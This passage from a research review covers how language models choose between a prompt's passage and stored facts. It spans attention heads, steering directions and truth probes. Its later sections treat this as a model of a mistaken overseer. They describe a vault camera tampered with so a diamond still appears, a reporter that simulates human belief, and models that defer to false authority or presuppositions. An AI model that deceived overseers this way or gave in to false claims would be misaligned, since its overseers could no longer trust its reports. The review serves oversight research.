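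Pair accuracy in the fine-tuned model was 83 per cent with the switch and 95 per cent with written instructions. The same direction also worked in the instruction-tuned model that had not been fine-tuned on the task, where accuracy was 73 per cent with the switch and much lower with written instructions. In the base model, accuracy with the switch was 0 per cent without worked examples, but with ten examples it was higher than in the fine-tuned model. Gemma and Mistral each had a direction that worked in a similar way.

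The training procedure accepted any direction that changed the answer, so the switch's success doesn't prove that the model normally uses u. Better evidence comes from runs without the intervention, where u · h differed more between the two instructions in versions of Llama that were better at the task, with a correlation of 0.908.

### Heads that promote one answer

Earlier studies looked in attention heads for what determines whether a model's answer follows the passage or its memory. In each attention step, several heads work in parallel, and each reads from earlier tokens and adds its result to the residual stream.

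In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4B false sentences such as "The capital of Poland is London" and measured how much each of its 384 attention heads raised the score of London relative to Warsaw. One head consistently favoured the memorised capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of passage answers from 26 to 86.2 per cent and lowered the share of memory answers from 43 to 4 per cent. Strengthening the head raised the share of memory answers only to 50 per cent.

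This head doesn't seem to be a general switch between passage and memory. When Yu and colleagues made the same changes on CounterFact, which covers many subjects, answers from the passage and answers from memory both became rarer. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, so it may simply help the model recall places.

*Competition of Mechanisms* found that a fact can win without any head promoting it. In GPT-2 small, two heads accounted for about 70 per cent of the total push against the false answer. Both attended to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its score, and neither did much to raise the true answer's score. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of prompts on which the fact won from 4 to 50 per cent, although this changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised the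 share from 30 to 50 per cent. In the France example, heads like these would make the model answer Paris by making London less likely.

The replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main results in both models but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama-3.1-8B, where one head strongly promoted the false answer while support for the fact was spread over several. In GPT-2 small, the intervention didn't work on subjects that were rare in the original dataset, more than half of which was about vehicles and computers.

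Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, describe two kinds of attention head in the later layers. Memory heads recall the stored answer, and context heads copy the answer from the passage. When GPT-2 XL was about to answer from memory, stopping the last token from attending to the false city made the memory answer more likely. Stopping it from attending to the country's name in the passage made the memory answer less likely, which suggests the model used the name to look up the capital. Removing the context heads raised the share of memory answers from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, averaged over eight models. Removing the memory heads raised the share of passage answers from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent.

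### When a head changes sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* disputes this division of labour. Its main analysis removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time, on questions about capitals. Removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the passage answer by 0.13 when the passage was a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the passage was a coherent false paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the passage answer with the sentence, two had the opposite effect when removed with the paragraph. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that Yu and colleagues' earlier result does not generalise well.

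Removing more of the helpful heads at once can also work less well. After a false paragraph, the average probability of the memory answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers removed the most helpful head and 0.24 when they removed the top three, but fell back to 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which can change what they do.

The method therefore runs the model twice. The first run is normal and saves the outputs of a few heads, chosen because changing them helped in every type of conflict. The second run adds scaled copies of these outputs to the same heads. Because the outputs were saved during a normal run, they don't reflect the side effects of the other changes. When Gemma-2b was given false paragraphs on six subjects, the method raised its average accuracy from 0.2 to 73.4 per cent. A single-run version reached 52.7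 per cent, and the head-removal method of Jin and colleagues reached 42.4. The researchers had chosen the heads using only questions about capitals.

This is strong evidence that a coherent paragraph does not erase the stored fact. Gemma still had most of the information it needed to answer correctly.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason for heads with two roles. It analyses a two-layer transformer that learns both to recall a fact about a subject and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In a simplified setting, ordinary training puts both abilities into the same attention head. When a prompt calls for both, they conflict, and the answer depends on which association is stronger.

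### Sparse features and deprecated code

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They divided conflict prompts by whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory, and picked the features that best predicted which source it used. To steer the model towards memory, they subtracted the features associated with the passage and added those associated with memory.

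On swapped-name passages, steering Llama-3-8B toward memory raised its share of memory answers from 26.6 to 47.5 per cent. Steering it toward the passage raised its share of passage answers from 42.7 to 77.7 per cent. The steering edited layers 13 to 16, close to the range Minder and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B by a different method.

Steering has worked less well for code. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, had Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters write Python programs, then told them that a function or operator they had used no longer existed. The models usually kept using it. The researchers also trained a probe to identify the source of an answer, using questions about capitals and Olympic winners. On code, the probe was near chance at most layers, though it reached 80.65 per cent accuracy in the largest model. Steering that model with a direction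 from the same questions switched the source in only 12.6 per cent of code cases.

Some of Bae and colleagues' success rates also rest on very few prompts. For capitals, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rates were 20 per cent for switching towards memory and 1 per cent for switching towards the prompt. With 100 prompts and an overall rate of 2 per cent, this seems to mean one success in about five prompts and one in about 95. The direction itself may be part of the problem, because they built it from the difference between prompts with and without a conflict. It may therefore have captured the presence of a conflict more than the choice of a source.

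### How the accounts differ

The table compares the larger effects. The starting points differ because the models, prompts and datasets do.

| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | Memory answers | Passage answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | One head | 43% → 50% | 26% → 86% |
| *Competition of Mechanisms* | GPT-2 small | Two attention values | 4% → 50% | – |
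| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight | Removed heads | 50% → 94% | 50% → 89% |
| *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* | Gemma-2b | A few heads, two runs | 0.2% → 73% (false paragraphs) | 39% → 58% (swapped names) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Sparse features | 27% → 48% | 43% → 78% |

Both Yu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found it harder to steer models towards memory than towards the passage, but Jin and colleagues got large effects in both directions. The studies also disagree about what makes a model answer from memory. *Competition of Mechanisms* attributes it mainly to suppression of the false answer, whereas Jin and colleagues describe heads that retrieve the true one. Both could happen in the same model.

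The sharpest disagreement is over whether any part of the model has a fixed role. Heads that sometimes support the passage and sometimes support memory are hard to reconcile with permanent memory heads and context heads, but they are compatible with the switch that Minder and colleagues describe. If the residual stream encodes which source the model will use, that signal could determine which source a later head supports. An experimenter could test this by setting the switch to each source in turn and measuring whether the heads change roles.

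### The switching test

In the switching test, researchers change whether the model answers from the passage or from memory, then check whether the truth probe's output changes too. This differs from the interventions along a truth direction described earlier, in which researchers change the activations that the probe reads and measure the effects.

In the France example, the prompt contains the London passage and the question "Is London the capital of France?" A second prompt asks about Paris instead. The experimenter sets the switch to the passage, records the model's answers and the probe's scores, then sets it to memory and repeats the measurements. No word of either prompt changes. As before, let g be the probe's score for Paris minus its score for London. The scores might look like this:

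| Probe | g, switch set to passage | g, switch set to memory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-tracking | −4 | 4 | Moves from London to Paris |
| Memory-tracking | 3 | 3 | Stays on Paris |
| Passage-tracking | −5 | −5 | Stays on London |

A probe whose g moves only from −4 to −1 probably responds to both the passage and the answer.

The experimenter also needs a passage that corrects the model, such as the one naming Canberra, to tell a probe that tracks memory from one that tracks truth. A truth probe should favour Canberra whether the model is set to follow the passage or its memory.

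The switch doesn't always work, so the experimenter should keep only the prompts on which the answer changed and report how many were left out. Minder and colleagues trained their switch on questions that call for a name, so the experimenter would also need to check it on yes-or-no questions. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is a good model to start with because the switch works on it without fine-tuning, which might alter the truth direction.

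As in the tests with instructions, the experimenter should use one frozen probe throughout. Jayabahu also recommends separating the output symbol from its meaning. Here, the model could answer "A" or "B", with "A" meaning "Yes" in half of the prompts and "No" in the rest. A probe that only detects which letter the model will output would then do no better than chance.

A brief search found no study that had run this test on a truth probe. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they steered Llama-3-8B at layer 15 while it read contradicting passages, then applied a probe trained to detect conflicts. Steering towards memory made the activations harder to distinguish from those without a conflict, and steering towards the passage made them easier to distinguish. The passages stayed the same, so the results should not have changed if the probe responded only to awkward editing in the text. However,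 the change began at the steered layer, so steering may have moved the activations directly along the probe's direction.

### Layer order

An intervention can't affect earlier layers. Bürger and colleagues' truth probe, which separated clear truths from falsehoods in Llama-3-8B, read layer 12. Minder and colleagues applied their switch after layer 16 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. A probe at layer 12 would give the same output at both settings whatever it tracked, so an experimenter could mistake it for one that tracks memory or one that tracks the passage.

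Layer 17 may also be too early to read, because the passage answer seems to appear only after layer 24. The experimenter should apply a probe at every layer from 16 onwards, after checking on anchor items that each probe still separates true from false. If the verdict stays the same until the model's answer appears and then changes with it, the probe is probably tracking the answer.

### Overlap between the two directions

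Suppose the truth probe's direction w is not at right angles to the switch direction u. Changing the switch from c₁ to c₂ then shifts the probe's score at that layer by

(c₂ − c₁)(w · u)

even if nothing else about the activation changes. If w · u is 0.25, moving the switch from −6 to 6 adds 12 × 0.25 = 3. A score of −1 for London becomes 2, and the probe appears to have accepted the passage.

But the score for Paris also rises by 3, so g stays the same, which is a good reason to compare the two candidates instead of relying on the score for London alone. The shift cancels exactly only at the edited layer, because later layers can process it differently for the two questions. Passages that correctly name Paris are again a control, since any change in g on those prompts is a side effect of the intervention.

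Making w perpendicular to u would not fully solve the problem. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a second truth probe perpendicular to their first, and it still did better than chance. Information related to truth can therefore lie along several directions, and the switch might overlap with one that the first probe misses.

### Activations outside their normal range

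A large enough change can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would, and a probe's output on them may be meaningless. When Zhao and colleagues removed the features for one source without adding those for the other, Llama gave neither the passage answer nor the memory answer to any question. Yu and colleagues multiplied a head's output by −0.7, which reverses its signal, and such a reversal may never happen naturally.

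The experimenter can copy the value of c from a real prompt with the opposite instruction instead of setting it to 6 or −6. This keeps the value realistic, although its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Pushing the activations equally far in a random direction shows how much the probe's output changes from disturbance alone. The model should also still answer unrelated questions correctly. If it can't name the capital of Italy with the switch on, a change in the probe's output about France is not evidence of what the probe tracks.

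## Conflicting passages as a model of a mistaken overseer

Researchers want to know whether a truth probe favours Paris after the London passage partly because they can't yet directly test a more important case, in which a model's overseer knows less than the model and believes something false. This belief affects the prompts the overseer writes and the answers they approve, but a good method should still recover what the model knows. The passage stands for the overseer's false belief, and the model's memory of Paris stands for its superior knowledge.

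### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a standard illustration of the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks a series whose video looks good to people. In some cases the video will show a diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera. A system that predicts this video correctly presumably represents the tampering somewhere, so its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal state. People supply the training answers in cases simple enough for them to judge.

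Two kinds of reporter could do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the vault into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it on its pedestal, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. If the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

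A probe that tracks the passage resembles a human simulator for a reader who knows only the passage, and a probe that tracks the model's memory resembles a direct translator as long as that memory is correct. The two probes give the same answer on anchor items, just as the two reporters do in training.

The case for using conflict items as a stand-in for a mistaken overseer rests on four premises:

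1. The model holds the true answer.
2. The passage plays the role of the overseer's belief.
3. The right output is the stored fact.
4. Success or failure on these items carries over to questions that no human can check.

### Do activations hold more than the output?

The first premise is easy to check for the France example, since the model answers Paris without a passage. However, an overseer needs a probe only if the activations contain information that the output doesn't. A conflict item creates this gap between activations and output artificially, and there may be almost no gap on ordinary questions.

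Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that knowledge that seemed hidden inside a model was largely visible in its output scores. They asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe trained on other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89, because "YES" usually led by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using the activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the output's.

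Other results suggest that the gap is often small. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised the AUROC for spotting errors by 0.002 to 0.060. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a gain of at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from the prompt alone. It suggests this is because the model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so its activations must encode that, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world.

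*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports some contrary evidence. Linear models trained on a language model's activations, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than that language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over fifty labelled questions, then picked the answer that lay furthest along the resulting direction. On science questions, this method was right 10 to 32 percentage points more often than picking the answer whose wording the model gave the highest probability. That baseline is weak because a correct answer in unusual words gets a low probability.

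The gains were largest, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, some of which a mistaken overseer is likely to share. But the large gains depended on fitting the direction with labels from the same kind of question, and an overseer who held the misconceptions could not have supplied those labels. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted on science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points.

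A gap can therefore exist, and we know there is one when a model answers London but retains the fact about Paris. But the London passage may only have lowered Paris's score in the output, and Paris may still score differently from an arbitrary city like Rome. If so, the overseer could find the answer by reading the output more carefully.

### A document is not a supervisor

Models respond differently to a claim in a document and a claim made by a supervisor, although the second premise treats them as the same. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that models answered correctly and added an endorsement of a wrong answer, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, the source's endorsement changed between 45 and 88 per cent of the correct answers, and in most models it had more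 effect than the user's.

They also found separate directions in the activations for the two kinds of endorsement. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced them by 11 and 42 points, respectively. Two other open models showed the same pattern. A method that remains accurate when a document is false might therefore still fail when the person in charge makes a false claim.

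The two directions are very similar, though, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99 (1 means identical). A direction fitted on trivia questions with source endorsements also affected how models responded to users. When a user kept repeating a false claim, adding this direction to GPT-OSS-20B raised the share of conversations in which the model gave in from 39 to 91 per cent. So we can probably learn something about overseers from experiments with documents, but researchers need to test the two separately. Kumar and Chopra measured the models' answers, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison with a truth probe.

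### Errors that nobody states

A mistaken overseer may never state the mistake. Someone who believes that London is the capital of France might ask, "Which river runs through France's capital, London?" The false claim is a presupposition of the question, which takes it for granted. A false presupposition models an overseer's error better than a conflicting passage does, because people rarely write out what they assume.

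*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries. Each claim appeared in five wordings, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, averaged over the wordings, and 37 to 70 per cent with the strongest wording. Overall accuracy was only 2 to 11 points higher with reasoning turned on than with it off.

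The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. This suggests that the models sometimes had doubts that a probe might detect, but it doesn't show that they knew the right answer. The averages include the neutral wording, so some of the failures must be ordinary ignorance. A model that writes a one-sided article may also just be doing what the user asked. The evaluation dates from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

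Some false-premise questions are about things that don't exist. A model has no stored facts about such things for a probe to recover, so the probe could at most flag the premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, including some of this kind. The model made up answers to 69 per cent of the 110, and it refused fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary questions. The analogy with a mistaken overseer requires false premises that contradict something the model knows.

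An overseer's false assumptions can also enter the training labels, and a passage in a prompt doesn't imitate that. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. A linear probe trained with correct labels averaged 72 per cent accuracy on the original strong model. The same kind of probe reached 78 per cent after the strong model had been trained on the weaker model's partly wrong labels. In this case, the training made the truth easier to read, at least for someone with correct labels for the probe.

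*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that language models learn to predict what people will write, so they may copy a human overseer's mistakes more easily than another model's. If the overseer makes the same mistake in every relevant label, copying it is also the simplest way for the model to fit those labels.

### Telling the model how good its overseer is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the quality of the oversight in each training example, instead of looking for the truth behind a mistaken overseer's influence. The model can then learn how the rewarded answer depends on who is judging it. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better judge than any in training.

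In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, a measure of how easily the judge was swayed. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so accepting a wrong answer sometimes earned more than rejecting it. The prompt described how easily the judge was swayed, and at test time it described a judge who could not be swayed at all.

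The model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without the descriptions. Randomly shuffled descriptions gave no improvement, so the benefit came from their content. But the method failed in three of nine runs. The test was also fairly easy, because whenever s was below 1, the training had already rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers.

Another experiment used only politically slanted training articles, so no example showed the desired behaviour. When asked for an unbiased article, the model trained with the descriptions gave even-handed responses 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without them. The original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the method only partly offset the loss of even-handedness.

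For knowledge conflicts, one could train a model on passages with descriptions of how carefully someone had checked them, then ask for the answer that a fully informed judge would approve. This avoids finding a truth direction, but developers must know roughly how reliable their oversight was, which is difficult if everyone involved shares the same false assumption. The model might also fall back on human simulation if the description suggests only a more careful person, giving the answer that person would reach.

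### Memory is not quite the target

People often supply a document, such as a recent news report, because they want it to override the model's memory. This counts against the third premise as stated. Restricting the test to false passages would avoid this objection, but the test then couldn't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks the model's memory.

The vault example suggests a better target. The predictor combines the first part of the video with its general knowledge to work out what is happening, and the direct translator reports that result rather than what the predictor believed beforehand. In a knowledge conflict, the corresponding result is the model's judgment after it has taken the passage into account. The third premise should therefore be that the right output is this judgment, which matches the stored fact only when the passage gives no good reason to abandon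 that fact.

### Facts that people already know

The fourth premise is the weakest. A real person who read the London passage would not believe it, because nearly everyone knows that Paris is the capital of France. A human simulator uses everything a person knows, so it would answer Paris too. A probe that favours Paris may therefore be tracking what people generally believe, in which case it would fail on the questions where people are wrong.

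Well-known facts may also be unusually easy to recover. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that models have probably seen many test questions, or similar ones, in their training text. Future models may work out things that no text states, and this knowledge could be harder to elicit. The paper does include an encouraging result from computer vision, in which an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervised a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model then classified images much better than AlexNet did.

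The France example also leaves out a step that is central to the vault example. The predictor might represent the vault by what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack", so a direct translator has to convert one description into the other. It doesn't have to do this for the capital of France, because the model learned that fact in the words people use.

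Crude swaps make it even easier for a probe to succeed. The internal "false" signal in an unmodified Qwen3-8B suggests that a model may immediately represent the claim about London as false. A probe could rely on that reaction, which an expert's plausible mistake might not produce.

These objections mainly weaken the evidence from a method's success. If a method can't recover a famous fact from a model that plainly knows it, there is little reason to trust it with obscure knowledge. It might still cope with some real overseers, though, because a persuasive page about London could influence the activations more than an assumption the overseer barely mentions. Canavan and colleagues similarly argue that the usual tests of label-free methods are so easy that results on them don't predict performance on tasks beyond human ability.

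### A closer stand-in

Experimenters should compare a probe with the model's own scores for Paris, London and Rome after the passage, and with its answer to a plain question. This would show whether the probe adds information beyond the model's output, and so address the objection that activations may hold little more than the output does.

The same false claim should appear in a document in some prompts and in the overseer's own message in others, because a document is not a supervisor. Other prompts should contain true claims that correct errors in the model's memory, since people often want a passage to override what the model remembers. The false claims should be mistakes a competent person could make, like the medical error in the documents Luo and colleagues used, so that a model can't reject them just because they are crude.

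Replacing facts that people know with facts they don't takes more work. One could invent a country, train two copies of a model on documents that give it different capitals, and then show both copies the same passage naming a third city. This follows a test described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which compares two vaults that look identical on video, though only one has been robbed. A human simulator gives the same answer for both vaults. Similarly, a probe that gives the same answer for both copies can't be reading what each one learned. It also can't rely on general human beliefs, because people have none about this country. In a harder version, the training documents would never state which city is the capital and would only mention where the parliament meets and where ambassadors live, so the model would have to infer the answer.

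Experimenters could imitate a mistaken assumption that runs through an overseer's work by building it into many differently worded questions and some of the training labels, without ever stating it. They would train the probe only on labels that this overseer could have supplied, including the wrong ones, and keep the correct labels for the final score.
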